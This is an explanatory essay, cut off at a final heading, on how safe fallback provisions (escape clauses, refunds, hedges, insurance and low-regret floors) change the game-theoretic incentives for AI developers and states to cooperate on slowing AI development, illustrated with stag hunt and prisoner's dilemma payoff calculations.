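# Safe fallback options as a tool for securing cooperation on AI safety

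## What is a safe fallback, and why might an AI safety agreement need one?

A safe fallback is any provision that limits a party's loss if cooperation fails. Such provisions are common in contracts and treaties. For example, a treaty may let a member suspend its obligations in an emergency, and a club may return deposits if too few people join. Agreements on AI safety could include them too. Companies or governments might agree to test their most capable systems before release, or to slow development for a time. Whoever keeps either promise gives something up, and much of the benefit comes only if the others keep it too.

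Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described itself as a party in this position. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that design their own successors, the company said it expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, and if each could verify that the others had stopped. It expects a pause by one laboratory to achieve much less, because this would change who is in front, and a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Several heads of rival companies voiced support for a slower pace later that year, but the obstacle described in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) remained, since each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

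A company in that position already accepts much of the argument about the dangers of AI, so more of it will probably not move the company very far. The obstacle is the loss it would take if it slowed down and nobody followed, and a fallback is meant to reduce that loss.

### The stag hunt

The standard game theory model for this situation is the stag hunt, which comes from a few lines in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's eighteenth-century discourse on inequality. Rousseau imagined early humans hunting a deer together. Each man understood that he had to keep his post, but if a hare came within reach he chased it, with little concern that his companions would lose the deer. Rousseau's hunter leaves because he cannot think beyond the present moment, whereas the hunter in the modern game can think ahead and leaves because he suspects the others are about to. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, called it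 "a story that became a game" and pointed out that the story leaves a lot open, including how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer.

The political scientist Jervis applied the story to states in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* in 1978. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so a policy that brings mutual rewards if others cooperate may bring disaster if they do not. Because states know this, they can all end up worse off than necessary, even when every one of them would be content to keep the status quo.

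In the simplest version there are two parties, and each chooses without knowing what the other will do. To *cooperate* is to keep the costly joint commitment. To *hold back* is to stay out of it, so an AI developer that "holds back" in this sense is one that carries on at full speed. One party's payoff is R when both cooperate, T when it alone holds back, P when both hold back and S when it alone cooperates. (The letters come from work on another game, the prisoner's dilemma, where they stood for reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff.) The following numbers will serve throughout:

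| | The other cooperates | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 9 | S = 0 |
| **Hold back** | T = 7 | P = 5 |

These payoffs are an illustration, not an estimate for any company or state. The game is a stag hunt because of the order of its payoffs, which *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) gives as R > T ≥ P > S. In the simplest form of the game, T and P are equal. For example, Miękisz, in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, values a stag at 10, which two hunters share, and a hare at 3, which a hunter gets whatever the other does. For AI developers it makes more sense to put T above P, because a developer that presses on while its rival slows down gains a lead it would not gain if both pressed on.

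If the other party cooperates, you get 9 by cooperating and 7 by holding back. If the other party holds back, you get 0 by cooperating and 5 by holding back. So each party does best by matching the other. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no party can do better by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria in which the parties make definite choices, one where all cooperate and one where all hold back. Parties can therefore keep racing without any of them making a mistake, even though they would all prefer that everyone stop. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) calls it a *coordination failure* when a group ends up in the worse equilibrium. The better equilibrium is just as self-supporting. Once both parties cooperate and expect each other to continue, a party that leaves loses 2 units even if nobody punishes it.

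That last property disappears if T is larger than R, because a party then gains by holding back when the other cooperates. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma (provided P is still above S), and its only equilibrium is for both to hold back. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) distinguishes the two games by motive, with players holding back out of fear in a stag hunt and out of both fear and greed in a prisoner's dilemma. A fallback can ease the fear but does little about the greed, so its value depends heavily on which game AI developers are in, and people disagree about that. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms has the two equilibria of a stag hunt, racing and pacing, but only when the risk of disaster is intermediate.

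### How sure does a party have to be?

Two properties might tip the parties towards one equilibrium or the other. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if it is better for everyone than the other equilibrium. Here that is joint cooperation, which gives each party 9 rather than 5. An equilibrium is *risk dominant* if a party loses more by deviating from it than by deviating from the other. A party that deviates from joint cooperation loses 2 units (9 − 7), while one that deviates when both are holding back loses 5 (5 − 0), so holding back is risk dominant. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant action is also the better one when the other side is equally likely to do either. Here, cooperating would yield 4.5 on average and holding back would yield 6.

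So the outcome that everybody prefers is also the one that looks worse to somebody who has no idea what the other side will do. A party usually has some idea, however, and the useful quantity is how confident it must be before cooperating becomes the better bet. Let p be the probability, in its own estimate, that the other side cooperates. Cooperating yields pR + (1 − p)S on average, and holding back yields pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is better when

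p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S),

and solving for p gives

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the *critical belief*, the probability of the other side cooperating at which the two choices are equally good. Above it, cooperating is the better choice. With the numbers above, the critical belief is 5 / (2 + 5) = 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

In the formula, P − S is the regret of cooperating alone, since the party got 0 and could have had 5. R − T is the regret of not cooperating when the other party did, since the party got 7 and could have had 9. A party should cooperate when the odds of the other side cooperating are better than the ratio of the two regrets, here 5 to 2. This standard is demanding enough to prevent cooperation even when both sides want it. Suppose two developers each think it 60 per cent likely that the other will slow down. Both would like joint restraint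 best, but neither slows down, because the expected value of cooperating is 5.4 and that of not cooperating is 6.2.

The same fraction is also the tipping point in a large group. Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, study a population whose members meet at random and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Cooperation spreads to everyone if the share of cooperators starts above the critical value, and dies out if it starts below. With the present numbers, cooperation would die out even in a group where 70 per cent cooperate at the start. Holding back is risk dominant exactly when the critical value is above one half, that is, when P − S is larger than R − T.

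In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this reasoning to AI companies. There, "cooperate" means investing an acceptable amount in responsible development. They list five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, which is p. The other four are payoffs: a high value for joint cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from not cooperating when the other side does, and a bad outcome when no one cooperates. Jervis gives nearly the same list for states in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, although he derived it from a prisoner's dilemma.

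A fallback that protects a lone cooperator raises S, the factor that Askell and colleagues call "Low Exposure". If it raises S from 0 to 3 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, the regret of having cooperated alone falls from 5 to 2, and the critical belief falls from 5/7 to 1/2. The two developers with their 60 per cent estimates now both do better to slow down (an expected payoff of 6.6 against 6.2), even though neither trusts the other more than before. Trust may well grow afterwards, because each can see that the other has less to fear, and Askell and colleagues note that better incentives and greater trust tend to reinforce each other.

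When P − S is small to begin with, the party can make a *low-regret commitment*, one that leaves it only slightly worse off, on balance, even if nobody else makes it. It is hard to say in general how many AI safety measures are like this. Askell and colleagues give some reasons why caution may be less of a disadvantage than a company fears. Customers may pay more for a safer product, and a company that comes second can sometimes learn from the front-runner's research and overtake it. But they also expect responsible development to take more time and money than careless development, and that hurts most where being first is very valuable.

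This analysis treats cooperation as all or nothing, which Askell and colleagues concede is too simple. Companies can invest in safety to different degrees, they can fall short without meaning to, and a rival may be unable to tell whether they have kept their word. The analysis also assumes that the payoffs already account for each party's dislike of risk.

### Four kinds of fallback

Provisions that limit the loss from failed cooperation come in many forms, but most belong to one of four kinds.

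An *escape clause* lets a party suspend or leave an obligation under stated conditions. A lease may allow the tenant to move out early, with two months' notice, if her employer transfers her to another city. She still loses something, but she knows roughly how much before she signs. In an agreement to slow AI development, such a clause might let members resume work if an outsider came within a stated distance of the frontier. Members would still lose something by holding back while others did not, but the clause would let them put an end to that loss.

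A *refund* or *conditional commitment* ties a party's contribution to the contributions of others. A conditional commitment binds a party only if named others, or enough others, do the same. Many crowdfunding sites, for example, charge backers only if pledges reach the target. A refund instead returns what a party has already contributed if the others fail to do their part. If the mechanism works perfectly, a party whose partners fail it is no worse off than if it had never joined, so S equals P and the critical belief drops to zero. Anthropic's statement that it would pause if others verifiably did is a conditional commitment. Someone would have to verify that the others had paused, and Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. The terms would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides.

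A *hedge* is a capability that a party keeps ready in case the agreement collapses. A commuter who joins a car pool but keeps her own car has one. She can rely on her neighbours because she can still get to work if they don't turn up. A developer that paused could likewise keep its chips and research staff together, ready to start again. But the commuter's car would have been just as useful if she had never joined the pool, and it makes dropping out easier when she would rather drive alone. Whether a hedge helps cooperation therefore depends on who benefits from it and in what circumstances.

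The last kind, a *low-regret floor*, is a modest commitment that is worth keeping even if nobody else keeps it. If everyone in a block of flats fits smoke alarms, each resident is safer because of the neighbours' alarms, but a resident whose neighbours never fit them still benefits from her own. For an AI developer, the floor might consist of protecting its models against theft or testing them for dangerous behaviour before release. This commitment can stay in place if the more ambitious parts of an agreement fail.

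Actual proposals often mix these. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Once notified, other developers pause their work on similar models, and everyone resumes when the models meet defined safety thresholds. The pause begins only if a model fails the test, and the terms for ending it limit what each participant can lose.

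### What would it mean for such an agreement to succeed?

People who ask whether fallbacks make an agreement "succeed" may mean that it is signed, that it attracts members beyond the few who drafted it, that its members comply with it, or that it reduces the danger compared with what would have happened without it.

These can differ widely. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause certain training runs for six months. Felstead reports that it drew tens of thousands of signatories but that no laboratory paused, which he attributes to none being confident the others would follow. The letter was not binding, but a formal agreement can also gain many signatures and go unfollowed. The number of members is not much of a guide by itself either. A pause of the kind Anthropic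 has in mind needs several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, and a hundred signatures from companies far behind them would not make up for the absence of one of these laboratories.

Fallbacks make the four meanings harder to distinguish because the same provision can strengthen an agreement in one sense and weaken it in another. An easy exit may draw in cautious members but also let them leave at the first difficulty. A member that invokes an escape clause has not broken the agreement, so a treaty with generous clauses can have an excellent compliance record even though its members do little. A low-regret floor is easy to comply with partly because it requires so little, and most of the danger may come from what it does not cover.

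Counts of signatures and ratifications show who joined an agreement. A laboratory experiment can show whether people cooperate when a fallback is available, but with small sums of money at stake and no catastrophe. To find out whether an agreement made anyone safer, a researcher has to estimate what its members would have done without it. Many of them might have kept a commitment anyway if it was easy to keep on their own.

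## When does a fallback make cooperation more likely, and when less?

The effect of a fallback depends largely on who can use it. A *cooperator's protection* goes only to a party that cooperated, such as compensation for a company that slows down while its rivals carry on. It raises S, which lowers the critical belief. An *outside alternative* benefits a party that held back. For example, a government might promise contracts to developers that stay out of a pause. This raises P, T or both, which raises the critical belief.

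### Who gets the benefit?

The table starts from the game above and adds one provision at a time.

| Provision | R | T | P | S | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 5/7 (71%) |
| 4 units for a party that cooperates alone | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1/3 (33%) |
| 1 unit for a party that holds back | 9 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6/7 (86%) |
| 1 unit for any party whose partner holds back | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5/7 (71%) |
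| 1 unit for both parties whenever the agreement fails | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 (83%) |

Protection worth 4 cuts the regret of cooperating alone from 5 to 1. An outside alternative worth only 1 makes cooperation less likely because it raises the regret of cooperating alone from 5 to 6 and lowers the regret of holding back from 2 to 1. If it were worth 2, T would equal R, and a party would have no reason to cooperate even if it were sure that the other side would. To bring the critical belief back to 5/7 after an outside alternative worth 1, the parties would need cooperator's protection worth 3.5.

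The last two rows are provisions that apply whatever the recipient did. A payment to any party whose partner holds back raises S and P equally, so the critical belief does not change. A payment to everyone whenever the agreement fails also raises T, which makes cooperation harder. The car that the commuter keeps while in a car pool has much the same effect. Spare chips are probably closer to cooperator's protection, because a developer that never paused is already using its chips and so gains less from the ability to restart quickly than one that did pause.

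How much protection a party needs depends on how much it would lose. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival, which races throughout, catches up. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Protection worth about 1.5 per cent of the racing payoff would remove that loss. The parameters were chosen to illustrate the model, so the figure is not an estimate of what a real laboratory would lose, but the example shows that a small loss can be enough to keep a race going.

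Developers in a larger group find it harder to be confident that everyone else will cooperate. Suppose five developers must all keep an agreement for it to work. A developer that cooperates gets 9 if the other four do too and 0 otherwise. One that holds back gets 7 if the other four cooperate and 5 otherwise. Cooperating is then the better choice only if the probability that all four others cooperate exceeds 5/7. If they decide independently and each cooperates with probability q, then q⁴ must exceed 5/7, so q must exceed about 92 per cent. Protection that raises S to 4 lowers this threshold to 76 per cent, the fourth root of 1/3, while the outside alternative worth 1 raises it to 96 per cent. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, however. If the other four watch each other closely and always move together, a 71 per cent chance that they cooperate is enough even without a fallback.

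### Can a good floor get in the way?

A party can choose a low-regret floor instead of the full agreement, so the floor does not fit neatly into either category. Adding a third action to the two-party game shows the effect. A party that keeps only the floor gets 7 whatever the other party does, but it has not joined the full agreement, so a partner that cooperates fully still gets 0.

With the floor available, neither party has reason to hold back, since that pays at most 7 and the floor guarantees 7. If full cooperation fails to get started, both parties can keep the floor and get 7 each, instead of the 5 they would have got before. But the floor also makes full cooperation harder to choose. Full cooperation pays 9p on average, where p is the chance that the other party cooperates, so p must now exceed 7/9, or about 78 per cent. A party that dislikes risk would need a higher p. Suppose two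 developers each think the other is 75 per cent likely to cooperate. Without the floor, they would choose the full agreement, because it offers 6.75 on average and holding back offers 6.5, and each would get 9. With the floor, both choose the certain 7.

A floor makes full cooperation harder to justify only if it is worth more than about 6.4, the average value of holding back at a belief of 5/7. A floor worth 6, for example, raises the worst outcome from 5 to 6 without changing the critical belief of 5/7. A more valuable floor helps more when the full agreement would have failed anyway, but does more harm when it would have succeeded.

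The same measures work differently if the full agreement *reverts* to them when it fails. Suppose that both parties begin with the full commitment, and that a party whose partner doesn't keep it drops down to the floor, having lost 3 units in the meantime. Cooperating alone then pays 4 rather than 0. Trying the full agreement is better than going straight to the floor if

9p + 4(1 − p) > 7,

which requires p to exceed 60 per cent rather than 78. If the party notices sooner and loses only 1 unit before it drops down, a belief of 1/3 is enough. So the terms should make the floor the place where a failed agreement lands, and should get members there quickly.

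### The same argument between states

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argued for protecting the cooperator, although he ranked the outcomes rather than giving them numbers. He thought that fear of exploitation does more than anything else to keep states from cooperating. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today will probably chase a rabbit rather than help his companions hunt a deer, even if he prefers venison and trusts them. A well-fed hunter can risk joining them because he will survive if they abandon the hunt.

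Jervis also saw a benefit that the critical belief does not capture. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does, instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of danger. This turns a game of simultaneous choices into one in which it can move second. Such a state also needs fewer weapons, which makes it less frightening to others. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about disturbances on the Continent because the sea protected it. Austria had strong neighbours and could not wait for an aggressor to show itself, so it claimed a right to intervene in other countries' affairs.

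Protecting a rival can even make sense. Around 1960, some American defence analysts argued that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. A less vulnerable Soviet Union would have less to fear from holding back, so it would be more likely to do so.

Another of his examples is harder to classify. When Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was under white minority rule, one proposal would have guaranteed a fair price for the property of white residents who left. Jervis expected this to persuade more of them to stay, although it resembles an outside alternative. He assumed that they were all willing to stay if most of the others did, and that they wanted to leave early because they feared being among the last, when property would fetch less and fewer countries would take them in. Anyone who left could claim the guarantee, but it was worth most to those who had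 stayed longest. In the numerical game, a provision that raised S by 4 and T and P by 1 would lower the critical belief slightly, from 71 to 67 per cent.

Protection that comes from sheer strength is less helpful. A state that is safe because it is more powerful than its neighbours can exploit them from a position of safety. Its strength raises T as well as S, so its neighbours have good reason to worry.

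Jervis also recommended, following the economist Thomas Schelling, that parties break one large transaction into a series of small ones. This can protect them very effectively, and nobody has to pay for it. Suppose the payoffs in the original game build up evenly over a year, and each party learns at the end of each month what the other did. If both cooperated in the first month, both continue; otherwise both hold back from then on. A party that cooperates alone now gets nothing for the first month and 5 at the annual rate for the other eleven, a total of about 4.6 rather than 0. A party that holds back in the first month while the other cooperates gets the higher payoff T only for that month, and about 5.2 over the year rather than 7. The critical belief falls from 71 per cent to about 10. The calculation assumes a month of lost ground does only a twelfth as much harm as a year of it, and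 that a month is long enough to find out what the other side is doing.

### Insurance that nobody buys

Avramopoulos proposed a form of cooperator's protection that, in theory, never has to pay out. He designed it for Internet routing, where a network operator that installs a more secure protocol bears the cost but becomes more secure only if other operators install it too. An insurance carrier offers each operator a policy. An operator that buys one must install the protocol, and if coordination fails, the carrier pays it slightly more than the installation cost.

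In his model, parties that hold back always get the same payoff. In the game used here they get 7 or 5, so the policy has to be generous enough to beat both. Let the premium be 0.5 and the payout 6:

| | The other cooperates | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, uninsured** | 9 | 0 |
| **Cooperate, insured** | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| **Hold back** | 7 | 5 |

The argument then eliminates actions in two rounds. An action is *strictly dominated* if some other action does better whatever the other party does, and a rational party never chooses such an action. The first round eliminates holding back, because the bottom two rows show that insured cooperation gives a higher payoff in both columns. In the second round, each party realises that the other has also ruled out holding back. That leaves only the left-hand column, where buying the policy lowers a party's payoff by 0.5, so both parties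 cooperate without insurance. This outcome depends on the carrier's offer, even though the carrier sells no policies and so pays no claims.

Cooperating without insurance is not a dominant strategy at the start, because it yields 0 if the other party holds back. It becomes the best choice only for a party that trusts the other to have followed the first round of reasoning. A party without that trust can buy the policy and cooperate anyway, so it loses only the premium if the second round fails. The more serious risk is a failure in the first round, which depends on the insurer.

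The insurer has to be solvent. Ordinary insurers rely on houses seldom all burning down at once, but the claims on a failed agreement arrive together. If one of five developers held back and the other four had policies, the insurer would owe 24 units and would have collected 2 in premiums. If things went as the theory predicts, it would collect no premiums. Avramopoulos accepts that the insurer would have to commit a potentially large budget, so it would probably need a government or a very wealthy fund behind it.

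The parties also have to believe that the insurer will pay. With a payout of 6, insured cooperation is better than holding back, whatever the other party does, only if the probability of payment is above about 92 per cent. The mechanism thus replaces trust in a rival with trust in an insurer, which may or may not be easier to find. Insurance still helps when payment is less certain. If the parties put the chance of payment at 70 per cent, their best choice again depends on what they expect the other to do, but each needs to think the other only 46 per cent likely to cooperate, compared with 71 per cent without insurance.

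Finally, someone has to be able to establish who cooperated. Avramopoulos assumes that a third party can measure what each participant invested and check afterwards whether it used the cooperative strategy. He also assumes that commitments are enforceable, and suggests using international contract law to enforce them. These assumptions seem reasonable for network operators but much less so for rival governments. If the insurer could see only that the agreement had failed, an insured party could secretly hold back, take its 7 units and claim the payout too. It would end up with 12.5 units, more than it could get by cooperating, so the insurance would give it a reason to wreck the agreement.

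Secret defection is a serious possibility in AI development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its internal progress, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which simulates AI pauses by two rival countries, finds that the gains from cooperation can be large enough to justify verification, but an agreement also needs terms that deter a secret advance.

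### Committing only if the others do

Avramopoulos also proposes an election, which needs no insurer. Each party may vote to adopt the new technology, and the votes become binding only if everyone does. Anyone who then fails to adopt pays a penalty at least as large as the cost of adopting. He compares this to crowdfunding.

A party can vote and plan to hold back if the vote fails. In the two-party game, it gets 9 if the other party does the same, and 5 if the other party abstains and holds back. A party that abstains while the other follows this plan also gets only 5, because its abstention defeats the vote and the other party then holds back. As with other conditional commitments that work, S rises to the level of P, but the vote also removes the 7 that a party could otherwise get by letting its partner go first.

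Voting has a weaker theoretical guarantee than insurance. It is never worse than abstaining, but it is no better if everyone else abstains, so "nobody votes" remains an equilibrium. Whether people use such an opportunity has to be tested in experiments, including those with refunds. Requiring unanimity is also fragile in a large group, because one mistake can defeat the vote. Avramopoulos suggests that the votes of a sufficiently large subset would be enough.

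Parties may not need binding promises if they can watch each other prepare. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, imagines two hunters who each pack either stag-hunting gear or rabbit nets and then look at each other's equipment from a distance. A hunter who sees a mismatch can make a noise and scare off all the animals, so that both have to start again, losing only time. If each hunter occasionally packs for stag by accident, the other can always pack for stag and call off the hunt until the equipment matches. As observation becomes more accurate and delay less harmful, the probability that they hunt stag together approaches one, even if hunting rabbits is risk dominant.

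This fallback is a veto, and it works only if the other side has to respect it. Kuhle shows that if either hunter can force the hunt to begin without reducing their own payoff, the original equilibria return, including the bad one. That makes the result hard to apply to a pause in AI development, because a developer that wants to carry on can do so and its rival cannot veto that.

### What if the payoffs are slightly uncertain?

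So far we have assumed that the parties know the payoffs exactly and are uncertain only about what the other will do. In practice, a developer would have only a rough idea of what a pause is worth, and its rival would have a slightly different one. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that even a tiny amount of such uncertainty can determine which equilibrium the players reach. In a *global game*, the payoffs are random and each player observes them with a small error. For games with two players and two actions, they showed that as the error shrinks towards zero, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant outcome.

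Morris and Shin (2000) explain the reasoning with an example in *Global Games*. Two players decide whether to invest. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not. When θ is between 0 and 1, this is a stag hunt. Each player sees only a slightly inaccurate reading of θ.

A player whose reading is below 0 stays out, because investing looks like a loss whatever the other does. A player whose reading is just above 0 also stays out. The other player's reading is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is nearly an even chance that it is below 0 and that the other stays out. Investing would therefore lose about half a unit on average. A player with a slightly higher reading then has a reason to stay out too, and the same reasoning repeats for higher readings, up to 1/2. At readings above 1, investing is better whatever the other does, and similar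 reasoning shows that players also invest at lower readings, down to 1/2. Players therefore invest only if their reading is above 1/2, although both would gain from joint investment whenever θ is above 0.

A fallback lowers the cutoff value of θ above which players invest. Suppose a player who invests alone gets back a share c of the one unit it would have lost. A player at the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out, so investing is worth θ − (1 − c)/2 on average. The cutoff is where this equals zero, at θ = (1 − c)/2. Returning half the loss lowers the cutoff from 1/2 to 1/4. Returning all of it lowers the cutoff to 0, and the players then make every investment that benefits them both.

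If this theory is right, protection in a game with fixed payoffs changes the outcome only above a threshold. In the original two-party game, cooperation becomes risk dominant once S exceeds 3, so raising S from 2 to 4 would lead the parties to cooperate, but raising it from 0 to 2 would not. An outside alternative that adds 1 to both T and P moves the threshold from 3 to 5.

The threshold also rises with the number of parties. Morris and Shin show that in a larger group, a player at the cutoff considers every number of cooperators among the others equally likely. With five parties, the chance that all four others join is therefore 1/5. Cooperation is worthwhile if (1/5)(R − T) exceeds (4/5)(P − S), which with the present numbers requires S to be above 4.5. Since P is 5, the protection has to cover more than nine-tenths of the loss.

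These predictions are about idealised reasoners, and they become less firm in more complicated games. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the result to any number of players and actions, provided that each player wants to choose a higher action when others do. A single outcome still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors. So the theory may not give a clear answer for a game with a floor as a third action. Morris and Shin add that repeated play and other institutions often allow players to do better than the theory predicts.

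Talking first may not be enough to secure cooperation. Morris and Shin point out that if each player gains from the other's investment whatever it does itself, each has a reason to encourage the other to invest even while planning to stay out, so neither can count on the other's reports being honest. The same problem arises in the AI game because T is larger than P, so a developer that intended to carry on would still want its rival to stop.

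### Does protection make parties careless?

People with insurance may take less care to avoid the loss it covers, which economists call *moral hazard*. In an agreement, care might mean paying for inspections, settling disputes patiently or reassuring a nervous partner. A party with a good fallback has less reason to do any of this, because it has less to lose if the agreement collapses.

Suppose that such efforts reduce a party's payoff by 0.6 units and raise the probability that the other side cooperates from 75 to 85 per cent. For a party that cooperates, the extra ten percentage points are worth a tenth of the difference between R and S. Without protection, this gain is 0.9 units, so the party makes the effort. If protection raises S to 4, the gain falls to 0.5 units and the party stops making the effort. It is still willing to cooperate, since 75 per cent is far above the new critical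 belief of 33 per cent, but its partner is now less likely to cooperate. The same protection can therefore bring more parties into an agreement and make the agreement more likely to fail once they are in it.

Jervis considered a more hostile kind of misuse. Making a rival less vulnerable reduces one's power to coerce it, and the rival may take advantage of its protection to do harmful things. He still thought the sacrifice could be worthwhile because it makes cooperation more likely.

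The usual answer to moral hazard is to leave the insured party with part of the loss. In this example, a party keeps making the effort as long as S is below 3. Protection just below that level would lower the critical belief to slightly above 50 per cent and keep both parties working to preserve the agreement. The insurer could also protect only parties that can show they made the effort, but it would then have to verify that effort too.

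Jervis thought a different combination was best, one in which a state loses little if another exploits it but loses a lot in the long run if cooperation breaks down. In the numerical game, this means raising S modestly and lowering P. If S is 2 and P is 3, the critical belief is 1/3, the same as with the more generous protection, and effort is still worthwhile because it brings in 0.7 and uses up 0.6. But if the agreement fails anyway, both parties are left with 3 rather than 5.

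## Is competition in AI development the kind of game in which a fallback helps?

The calculations so far assume a stag hunt, with T below R, but AI developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma instead.

### Fear and temptation

P − S measures the fear of cooperating alone, and T − R measures the temptation to press ahead while the other side keeps its word. In the original game, P − S is 5 and T − R is −2, so fear is the only obstacle to cooperation.

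Now let T be 10, with R = 9, P = 5 and S = 0 as before. A party that holds back gets 10 rather than 9 if the other side cooperates, and 5 rather than 0 if it doesn't, so holding back is better whatever it expects the other side to do. Protection that raises S to 4 doesn't change this, because 5 is still more than 4.

Protection worth more than 5 turns the game into what game theorists call *chicken*, not a stag hunt. With S = 6, a party whose partner holds back does better to cooperate (6 against 5), but a party whose partner cooperates still does better to hold back. Each side therefore wants the other to be the one that cooperates. If they cannot settle who that will be, there is an equilibrium in which each cooperates half the time. Each then gets 7.5 on average, more than the 5 each gets when both hold back, but they both cooperate only one time in four.

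To remove the temptation, an agreement has to lower T or raise R. A penalty of 3 for holding back alone would be enough, as would an escape clause if the parties notice cheating quickly. Suppose again that payoffs build up over a year and that each party sees the other's choice after a month. A party that cheats in the first month now gets about 5.4 over the year, rather than 10, because its partner stops cooperating. But if both know when the agreement ends, each gains by cheating in the last month, so neither has a reason to cooperate the month before, and so on back to the start. Abraham, Kavner and Moon explain in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma needs an unknown or unlimited number of rounds, and players who care enough about the future. A stag hunt avoids this problem because nobody gains by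 cheating, even in the last month.

Askell and colleagues list five factors, which can be sorted by the motive each one weakens. The examples come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which summarises their paper.

| Factor | Effect | Motive it weakens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Exposure | Raises S | Fear | Electronics firms that gave up lead solder lost little if others did not, because the EU market required it |
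| Shared Downside | Lowers P | Fear | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up a body to inspect their plants |
| Low Advantage | Lowers T | Temptation | A maker of non-standard USB connectors gains little, because they fit few devices |
| Shared Upside | Raises R | Temptation | Companies that work on fraud and risk meet to exchange methods |
| High Trust | Raises p | Neither directly | Companies publish what they spend on safety |

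The solder rule protected the firms that complied. It also kept firms that ignored it out of the European market, which lowered T, the payoff from defecting while others cooperate. Askell and colleagues note that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but that the reverse is not true. If people are unsure which game they are in, measures that reduce the temptation to defect are therefore the safer choice, although they may be harder to agree on.

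### The case for each reading

Those who see AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma expect the winner to take most of the gains. If the first developer of a much more capable system secures lasting commercial or military supremacy, a rival's pause is the best time to press ahead. Cheating would also be easy to deny, since outsiders may not be able to tell a forbidden training run from an ordinary one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a moratorium by one country would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed out that shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities), the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the pro-racing view as a prisoner's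 dilemma but rejects it, partly on the grounds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Many public statements fit both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Axios argues that AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma because any laboratory or country that slows down alone risks defeat, but this is also true in a stag hunt. The games differ in whether a laboratory would carry on if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. Companies that say they would stop if others did are describing a stag hunt, if they mean it.

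*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes the fullest case for a stag hunt, though Katzke and Futerman prefer the name "trust dilemma". They argue that racing to superintelligence makes strategic sense only if it brings a decisive military advantage. But if superintelligence would bring that advantage, a state that is losing the race may attack before its rival finishes. A system able to defeat great powers would also be especially dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that took these dangers seriously would prefer that nobody built the system.

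Their illustrative payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives a critical belief of only 1/9. (The printed table swaps T and S, which would make cooperation the better choice in every case, contrary to the text.) They conclude that with such a low threshold, verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. If it cares only about avoiding disaster, it will hold back only when it is more than 90 per cent confident of Chinese restraint. A fallback that halved the harm it expected from a Chinese system would lower that threshold to 80 per cent, which is exactly how confident it already is.

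Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. This is a serious objection to compensation as a fallback, because no payment makes up for the loss of independence. The objection is weaker against a fallback that lets a state catch up before it loses its independence.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. If pressing ahead is bad for a developer whatever its rivals do, a developer that realises this can stop without a fallback.

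### Which beliefs decide between them?

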